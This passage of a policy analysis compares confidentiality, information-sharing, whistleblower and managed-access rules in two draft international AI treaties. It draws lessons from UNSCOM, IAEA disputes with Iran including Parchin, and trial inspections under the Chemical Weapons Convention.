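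### Who would read the company's report under the AI drafts

The book draft and the November draft both require their Information Consolidation divisions to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. But their rules on sharing information are opposite.

| Information | Book draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a lawful training run | The agency keeps it | The American and Chinese governments receive it |
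| Report of a run that the treaty body considers a violation | Every party receives enough to judge whether there was a violation | The American and Chinese governments receive it; no rule entitles other parties to it |
| Findings of a challenge inspection | The 15-member Executive Council receives what is pertinent to the treaty | The same rule applies to the inspectors, but the two governments also receive all the results that reach the treaty body |
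| Register of chips and their locations | No specific rule beyond the general duty to protect secrets | The American and Chinese governments receive it |

The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft would protect the French company well as long as the agency found nothing wrong. Other governments would not see the agency's report, and its staff would have no reason to send them the method.

If the agency found a violation, the protection would end, and the agency would have to give all parties enough information to decide for themselves. If a company had trained for too long, a log of chip use might be enough. But if it had used a forbidden technique, the proof could be the technique itself, in which case the agency would be sending dangerous knowledge to every government in the treaty. Governments could instead nominate a few experts to examine the evidence on the agency's premises. The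 draft also gives the company no chance to contest the finding before the agency shares the company's secrets.

Under the November draft, the US and Chinese governments would both receive the French report even if everyone agreed that the run was lawful. Scher and colleagues specify that the treaty body "does not filter or withhold information" from the two powers, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Officials in either government could therefore read about the method without visiting France.

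The model is better protected, because Article XIII gives parties no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. This rule deals specifically with models, so it should prevail over the general duty to share, even if the treaty body holds a checkpoint. But the text should say so, since a government could argue that a checkpoint is just information the treaty body has received. The article does not protect the training code or the inspector's notes.

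Two other clauses allow wider sharing. The Executive Council may give sensitive information to states it invites to a debate. The head of the treaty body may share detailed information with parties or the public if this "may be necessary" to reduce the chance of human extinction from AI. A warning about an imminent danger should not have to wait for a company's consent, but the second clause would be safer if it limited disclosure to what people need in order to act.

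### The case for giving both powers everything

Scher and colleagues justify this sharing on the grounds that the two powers would insist on doing their own analysis. If the treaty body could hold back evidence, each power would have to trust whoever decided what to hold back. A corrupt or careless official might leave out the one electricity reading that revealed a secret training run. If both powers received all the data, their separate teams of analysts could check the treaty body's work and each other's.

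They cite the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 as a precedent. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back, so neither had to rely on an international agency's summary.

The precedent supports an exchange between the two powers, since each could retaliate if the other misused what it learned. The exchange would still be unequal if one country's methods were much better, and that country might hesitate to sign. The November draft's list of approved techniques would reduce this problem, because both governments would already know the methods that developers may use.

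START I is a poor precedent for information from third countries, because it covered only the missiles of the states that exchanged the data. Under the November draft, France would receive nothing in return for its companies' secrets, and the United States and China could use them for their own industries. The CWC lets a government use confidential information only for the convention's purposes, but the draft puts no such limit on the two powers. If an American official passed the French method to an American laboratory, France would struggle to identify a clause he had broken.

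Unfiltered sharing could also harm the two powers themselves. If the United States sent the treaty body evidence of a secret Chinese data centre, the treaty body would have to give China the same evidence. China could then work out where the American satellite or spy had been looking and move the chips before an inspection.

Scher and colleagues recommend studying the "third party rule" of intelligence agencies, which forbids the recipient of a secret from passing it on without permission from the agency that supplied it. That rule conflicts with a duty to give both powers everything. Unless the treaty made an exception for intelligence, governments would probably withhold their best evidence.

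A narrower clause could preserve most of the benefit. Each power would receive all the monitoring data from the other's territory, except intelligence a government had supplied in confidence. For other countries, both powers would receive the treaty body's findings, and could send analysts to examine the underlying evidence at the site if they disputed a finding. They could use what they learned only for verification. American and Chinese analysts could still check the treaty body's work in France without holding a copy of every French company's code.

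### Investigations and penalties in the AI drafts

The treaty body must keep information secure, but the November draft does not provide for investigating leaks of company secrets or compensating their owners. Neither do the book draft's articles on training, inspection and disputes. By comparison, the OPCW devotes about 15 pages of its confidentiality policy to breaches.

A state could try the general dispute procedure, but under the November draft China could veto any finding that its officials had leaked a French secret. The procedure is even less suited to a leak by the treaty body's own staff, because there would be no accused state.

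Scher and colleagues write that IAEA staff "face criminal penalties for leaks", but they cite no source, and the claim is too strong. Neither paragraph 5 of the standard agreement nor the sentence they quote from the IAEA's Statute sets a penalty. The IAEA can discipline or dismiss staff, but it has no criminal court.

A leak that breached the agency's rules could lead to prison only if it were prosecuted in a country whose law made it a crime. The accused would normally have immunity for official acts, and if that immunity covered the leak, the Director General would have to waive it. To make leaks punishable by criminal penalties, an AI treaty would have to require each state to create the offence and specify in advance when inspectors lose their immunity.

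Both drafts require every state to punish people who do forbidden AI research, and the November draft refers to American nuclear law, under which unauthorised disclosure can lead to fines and imprisonment. But neither requires states to punish an inspector who sells a company's methods, even though the sale could spread the same dangerous knowledge.

Negotiators could copy the CWC's duty to investigate every allegation by a state, and let companies make allegations too. They would have to go beyond the CWC on compensation, perhaps with a fund that pays once an independent panel finds that a leak was more likely than not. The treaty body's regular budget could finance the fund. Under the November draft, the members of the Executive Council pay for that budget, so the United States and China would initially pay for leaks, which seems fair because they would receive most of the secrets.

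### Whistleblowers and void secrecy agreements

Both drafts make an exception to confidentiality for whistleblowers, whose protection overrides secrecy agreements. It covers anyone who in good faith gives the treaty body or a party credible information about a violation, a plan to break the treaty, or other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. The employer may not dismiss or sue the whistleblower, and the government may not prosecute them.

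The exception is necessary because a company could otherwise use its employment contracts to conceal a forbidden training run, by threatening to sue any engineer who reported it.

However, Article X of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers reports to "the ISIA or a Party", and any government that has joined the treaty is a party. An American engineer could therefore take evidence to the Chinese government without first telling the international agency. The draft does not limit the evidence to what is necessary, so the engineer might hand over the whole training program to prove that one part of it was illegal.

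The clause could also cover inspectors, since it protects public officials and anyone else with material information. An inspector who thought the treaty body was suppressing evidence could take that evidence to a government despite having signed a secrecy agreement. This would be a useful check on a corrupt treaty body. It would also give a spy an excuse for leaking, although the spy would have to show good faith and connect the disclosure to a violation or a serious danger.

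To limit the damage from disclosures, the treaty could ask people to report violations through the treaty body's confidential channel first. It could protect a report to another government only if the treaty body failed to act within a few days or the danger was immediate. It could also protect only as much disclosure as a person reasonably thought necessary to prove the violation.

Under the November draft, the treaty body must protect a whistleblower's identity, but must also give everything it receives to the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese training run, sharing the full report would reveal the engineer's name to the Chinese government. The duty to protect identity is surely meant to prevail, because the draft treats unauthorised disclosure of a whistleblower's identity as a violation. But even with the name removed, the details of the report could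 identify the engineer if only six people knew about the run.

### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

The fear that governments will use inspectors as spies has a well-known basis. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its experts. Because Iraq hid documents and equipment, UNSCOM relied heavily on foreign intelligence agencies. From the mid-1990s, it also eavesdropped on Iraqi security forces to learn how they were hiding evidence.

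Unnamed American officials told The New York Times in January 1999 that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden antennas in the relay stations that carried pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. According to the report, which cited government employees and documents, the antennas picked up Iraqi military communications, and the Americans did not tell UNSCOM about the antennas.

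These reports, together with accounts by former inspectors, leave little doubt that the United States gathered intelligence for its own use under cover of inspections. It is less clear how much UNSCOM's leaders knew. Its chairman, Richard Butler, denied that the commission had spied for any government. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in 1998, alleged that the United States took over the eavesdropping that year and gave UNSCOM only part of the results.

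Critics also alleged that the inspections had helped the United States and Britain choose targets for Operation Desert Fox, their bombing campaign of December 1998. The targets included Iraqi security organisations that inspectors had studied closely, which makes the allegation plausible. But the two countries had other sources, and the list of targets alone is not enough to establish which they used.

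UNSCOM's inspectors never returned to Iraq. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission and required its staff to work as international civil servants. This requirement was meant to separate the inspectors from the governments that had previously lent them.

The November draft, by contrast, would openly entitle two governments to the kind of information that one government took secretly in Iraq. Scher and colleagues mention Desert Fox as a precedent for military action against a violator, but do not discuss the spying. Openness is an improvement, because every state would know the terms before it signed, but it does not remove the military risk. The two powers would have an up-to-date list of every declared cluster's location, and the draft permits attacks on chips as a last resort. Scher and colleagues even say that one advantage of gathering chips in fewer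 places is that they are easier to disable.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA contains the same secrecy duty as the model text. In June 2025 Iranian media reported that captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, and that assassins later killed some of them. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities that month and killed several more scientists.

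The killings are well established, but the allegation that the IAEA leaked scientists' names came from one side of the conflict and relied on documents whose origin outsiders could not check. Israel could also have learned some names from public sources. In 2007 the UN Security Council published the names of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi in a sanctions list. Attackers killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020, and Israel killed Abbasi in June 2025. The IAEA could still have leaked other names, but a scientist's death is weak evidence that inspectors did so.

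Iran has a stronger complaint about the IAEA's reports. The agency sends confidential reports on Iran to the 35 governments on its Board, and journalists often quote them within hours. Somebody must be leaking the reports, but the quotations don't show whether the source is a member of staff or one of the governments. Paragraph 5 allows the agency to inform the Board, so Iran's information can become public even if the staff obey the rule.

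Secrets have apparently leaked to Iran as well. Shortly before the Israeli attack, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said the agency had clear evidence that Iranian authorities had obtained some of its confidential documents several years earlier. Iran rejected the charge. If Grossi was right, Iran could read what its investigators knew, which would have helped it prepare its answers and hide what they had missed.

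In July 2025, after the attacks, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The bombing was probably the main reason, but the accusations made it easier for Iranian politicians to present inspectors as accomplices. An AI treaty body would need a way to answer such a charge. It could record everyone who opened a file and let an independent commission examine the record. Under the November draft, however, that record would not show who had read the copies in Washington and Beijing.

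## Whether managed access has worked in trials and disputes

Most of the evidence on whether managed access works comes from practice inspections that governments held at their own sites around 1990, while they were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The hosts had real secrets to protect but no chemical weapons to hide, so the trials are much better evidence of whether managed access protects secrets than of whether it catches violators.

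### Practice inspections at British nuclear sites

Britain claimed to be the first country to try challenge inspections. In November 1990 a defence minister told Parliament that the government had completed six practice inspections at its own sites over two years, to find out whether sensitive sites could demonstrate compliance and still protect national security (Hansard 1990). Britain had given the other negotiators the results that July in its paper *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990).

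Graham Cooper, technical adviser to the British delegation at the talks, describes two of the sites in *Inspections on Request* (1990). One was a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons. The hosts did not want the inspectors to learn what all the bunkers held, so they let the inspectors choose 20 per cent of the visible bunkers and enter only those. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited while staff covered the parts whose appearance was secret, and anyone going in or out was checked to make sure they were not removing anything.

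At the other site, engineers designed and produced components for nuclear weapons. The hosts divided one especially sensitive building into about 40 zones, whose boundaries did not always follow the walls, and let the inspectors choose up to 20 per cent of them. Staff covered objects in the chosen zones. In some very sensitive zones, they marked out smaller sub-zones and let the inspectors choose again. Cooper reports that the inspectors, one of whom was a nuclear scientist, could not work out the building's purpose or the kinds and amounts of material in it.

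The British government considered managed access a success. After four trials at military sites, it concluded that inspectors could effectively check even a nuclear weapons store without learning its secrets (Greco 1991, *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*). At an expert workshop in 2002, John Walker of the British Foreign Office said one lesson of the British trials was that no building is too sensitive for some form of access (Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

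These judgments come from the government that owned the secrets. Its finding on secrecy deserves some weight because, with its own nuclear weapons at stake, it had good reason to be strict about leaks. But Cooper does not describe any test of what the inspectors had learned, such as asking the nuclear scientist to write down every inference from the visit.

The finding on compliance is weaker. Cooper argues that the free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them, because the hosts could not predict where the inspectors would go. That would probably deter a cautious violator, but a bold one might take the risk. If inspectors open eight of 40 zones and recognise any banned material they see, their chance of finding a violation depends on how widely the host has spread it:

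| Zones that contain banned material | Chance that inspectors find some |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 12 | 96% |

The covers and sub-zones would reduce these chances further. At the air force station, the inspectors also lacked the portable equipment to confirm that the weapons they saw were not chemical. Cooper says devices available later would have made this fairly simple. X-rays, ultrasound and neutron beams can help inspectors identify what a munition contains without opening it.

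No comparable instrument can distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one, because both use the same chips and much of the same code. The same program running on 16,000 H100 chips would be within the limit in the two later AI drafts after 16 hours but over it after 20. Other rules may require inspectors to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that some older inspection procedures never required such judgments.

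The British covers also depended on size. Cooper explains that each covered object or area was too small to contain anything relevant to the convention. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe applies similar reasoning to weapons such as tanks. Greco notes that a host may refuse to open any container less than two metres in width, height, length or diameter. An AI treaty could not safely exempt small objects, because a standard server cabinet is about 60 centimetres wide and, in the data centre described earlier, each one holds 32 H100 chips, twice the number a state may leave undeclared.

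A more demanding trial would give some hosts something to hide. A government could hold practice inspections at ten data centres, carry out a mock prohibited run at five, and count how often the inspectors missed a run or accused an innocent operator. A separate team could then question the inspectors to find out which of the operators' secrets they had learned.

### How hosts and inspectors behaved

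The British trials also showed that managed access depends heavily on the relationship between hosts and inspectors. In the early trials, hosts contested every bit of access, and inspectors who finally got into a building sometimes found it empty. This made them more suspicious, and they demanded to see more. Cooper therefore advises hosts to decide in advance the least they must hide at each site, and to allow more access in stages until only that remains hidden. Walker recalled that inspectors also became suspicious when the host helped so much that it seemed to be leading them.

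One mock inspection in Britain tested the fear that observers would spy. The organisers gave the person playing the accusing state's observer a list of things to find out. The hosts responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of concealing essential information. The confinement protected the hosts' secrets but made the result less believable. Tucker's workshop concluded that an observer needs enough access to vouch for the inspectors' work.

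Other hosts were less open than the British. Tucker reports that some of the worst briefings for inspectors were in exercises at American military sites, where staff tended to say as little as possible. This matters because the United States would be one of the two most important countries to inspect under the November draft. The British results depended on months of careful planning by people who wanted the method to work, and a defence ministry that disliked the treaty might not make the same effort.

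The teams in the British-Norwegian exercise of 2009, which used a cobalt source in place of a warhead, also had plenty of time to prepare. According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, they met in December 2008, six months before the main inspection, to negotiate the scope of the checks and visit the buildings. Under the AI drafts, a state would have 24 hours to open a suspected site.

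Other governments held trials at military and civil sites. France inspected one of its army ammunition depots in June 1990. The French government called the depot "not particularly sensitive" and wanted more trials, according to the bulletin that printed Cooper's article. Canada tested how inspections would affect business secrets at a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site in Quebec. Britain later held two joint inspections with Germany and tried the method at civil chemical plants, according to CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*.

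East Germany tried an approach that may suit AI better than the British one. Under the proposal that accompanied its *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990), inspectors would start with the least intrusive checks and move to the next stage only if the results made it necessary. The United States tested the same approach in two trials. At a data centre, inspectors could start with power readings, then check chip records, then rerun selected jobs, and read code only if those stages left it necessary. This would usually let an honest operator stop the process early, but a dishonest operator could use each stage to gain time.

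By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland had also held trials. Tucker notes that the teams had only about ten members, whereas inspecting a large industrial complex might require 30. In a Brazilian exercise, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 per cent of what they heard. During a trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift. The inspectors could not search them all, so they concentrated on tankers and lorries carrying drums.

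The trials mostly did not cover computers, so they provide little evidence about inspections that focus on them. Participants in Tucker's workshop learned that the OPCW did not recruit forensic computing experts, so inspectors could examine a hard disk only as far as their own skills and the host allowed. Chemical inspectors could manage without such experts because they had tanks, pipes and samples to examine.

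### Company secrets and the biological weapons protocol

*The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a campaign document against ratification from the National Center for Public Policy Research, cited US trial inspections as a sign that firms would lose confidential business information. The first real inspections turned out better than it predicted. *Arms Control* (2000), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, reported that the first seven American companies inspected under the convention had generally been able to protect their proprietary information.

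The nuclear record up to 1991 was similar. Greco describes cases of alleged misconduct by IAEA staff as few and not very significant, and suggests that too much secrecy could do more harm by weakening public confidence in the treaty. Both findings cover only leaks that somebody noticed, and seven companies are too few to reveal a rare problem.

Congress had asked about the seven companies because governments were negotiating a similar inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the draft protocol, states would have declared certain laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would have visited some of them at random and investigated suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other governments in Geneva that the United States could not accept the draft and that no changes would make it acceptable.

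Mahley, giving the American view, argued that the protocol would put both national security and confidential business information at risk. Visitors could learn about a strain of bacteria or a way of growing cells that a drug company might have spent years improving. He also argued that the protocol would not catch violators, because vaccine plants and weapons plants can use the same equipment and a violator could clean a fermenter before the visitors arrived.

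Supporters replied that the draft already contained strong protections. On a random visit, the host would decide how much the visitors saw, and American drug factories were used to inspections by their own government. Supporters accepted that visits could not prove the absence of a weapons programme, but they expected declarations and visits to make cheating harder and more expensive, because a violator would have to keep a false story consistent for years. Some also complained that the United States had worked to weaken the inspections throughout the negotiations and then rejected the draft because they were too weak.

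The supporters had the better case on company secrets, given those protections and the early experience with chemical inspections. The American doubts about detection were more serious, and stronger protections for hosts would have made detection even harder. Government secrets were probably at stake too. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret American research into defences against biological weapons, including a small germ factory that officials had built from commercial parts to see how easily terrorists could do the same. Inspectors on random visits might have asked awkward questions about such projects.

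The talks collapsed without a protocol, so nobody learned whether its version of managed access would have worked. For AI, the episode is mainly evidence of political resistance to inspections. The United States refused visits that would have left the host in control, and the AI drafts would go further by giving inspectors all the training code and supervised access to all the training data.

Biology is also a closer parallel to AI than chemistry is with regard to theft. A rival that obtained a few living cells of a valuable strain could grow more, much as it could copy a model from one stolen file. A trace of an ordinary chemical may reveal part of a recipe, but it doesn't give the thief a working copy of the product.

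### Why no state has used the CWC challenge right

The OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) reports about 1,300 inspections by the end of 2002, at facilities that 51 states had declared. But no state had requested a challenge inspection by the time of Tucker's workshop that year, and none is known to have done so since. The convention's rules for managed access have therefore never been tested on a state that another state had formally accused.

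Some states may obey the convention because they know that others could demand an inspection, but that threat did not stop Syria, whose forces used chemical weapons after the country joined in 2013, according to OPCW investigators.

Accusers may also doubt that an inspection would prove much. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find anything as clear as a filled chemical shell, and would at best find a pattern of discrepancies. If they found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and a guilty state could present the report as proof of its innocence. The choice of site might also reveal to the accused state where a spy or satellite had been looking.

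Another possible reason is fear of retaliation. An accused state could respond by requesting an inspection of its accuser, and a country with many secret military sites has the most to lose from such an exchange. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

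Challenge inspections can also strain diplomatic relations. In January 2002 John Bolton, then a senior American arms-control official, complained that some states wrongly treated them as an abuse of political power. The negotiators had foreseen this problem and, Cooper recounts, had begun to speak of "inspection on request" to make the procedure sound less hostile, but the final treaty went back to "challenge".

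Governments have also used less confrontational procedures. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, Germany asked the OPCW to test samples from him, and the following year 45 states used Article IX to put formal questions to Russia. Their questions fit poorly with the explanation by Andersson Sundén and colleagues that states stay silent when a great power protects the violator, because these states confronted the great power itself. They already had laboratory evidence of the poison, and an inspection would have required them to name a specific site in Russia where proof might remain.

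Low expectations and the need to protect intelligence probably explain most of the reluctance to request challenge inspections under the CWC, and larger powers also fear retaliation. An AI inspection might be more attractive in one respect, because a large undeclared cluster is harder to remove than a few shells. But retaliation would be a greater concern between the United States and China, since each has AI laboratories that the other would like to see. The AI drafts' limit of 20 challenge inspections a year may matter very little if accusers are as reluctant as they have been under the CWC.

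### Samples from Parchin

The IAEA has more experience of inspecting suspects. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which include IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol. He reports that these systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations, but that record would not include violations nobody discovered. Iran was not applying its Additional Protocol when the IAEA investigated Parchin, a military complex near Tehran.

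The International Atomic Energy Agency suspected that Iranian scientists had installed a large steel chamber in a building at the Parchin military site around 2000 and used it for explosives tests related to nuclear weapons. The agency asked to see the building in early 2012, and Iran refused. Over the following years, satellite photographs showed crews demolishing nearby structures, moving earth and altering the building.

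In July 2015, Iran and the IAEA made a confidential arrangement for the site alongside Iran's nuclear deal with six powers. That September, Iranian staff wiped surfaces inside the building to collect samples while the IAEA monitored them, reportedly by camera. Yukiya Amano, the agency's Director General, and his head of safeguards then briefly entered the building. Amano said the Iranians had followed the agency's procedures and the agency could vouch for the samples.

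Critics in the United States objected that a suspect was collecting evidence in its own case, and several former IAEA officials considered the arrangement highly unusual. Defenders answered that who held the cloth mattered less than whether the agency controlled where it went and what happened to it afterwards. Secrecy made the argument harder to settle, because members of Congress who had to judge the nuclear deal could not read the arrangement's terms.

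The IAEA reported in December 2015 that the samples contained two particles of apparently processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. Amano and his colleague had seen no chamber. But the evidence did not support Iran's claim that it had stored chemicals for making explosives in the building, and the agency concluded that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened.

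The IAEA's board closed its investigation into Iran's past nuclear work later that month, which allowed the nuclear deal to proceed but left the technical question about the building unanswered. In 2018 Israel released documents that it said its agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. American analysts reported that the documents included photographs of the chamber at Parchin. Iran said the documents were fabricated. If they are genuine, managed access in 2015 came too late to find equipment that had once been there.

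The arrangement seems to have protected Iran's military secrets, as there is no public sign that the visit exposed any. It failed to settle the suspicion mainly because Iran had more than three years to alter the site before the visit. The sampling method may have been sound, and the two particles suggest that the swipes could pick up very small traces.

The clause proposed earlier for the AI drafts would similarly have the operator search its own records while inspectors watched. Judging by Parchin, a suspicious host may accept this arrangement, but inspectors cannot recover what the host has already removed, however closely they watch. Deleting training logs would also involve no demolition work that satellites could photograph. A supervised search would therefore be most useful at a declared data centre, where the treaty body could compare the results with records from before the accusation.
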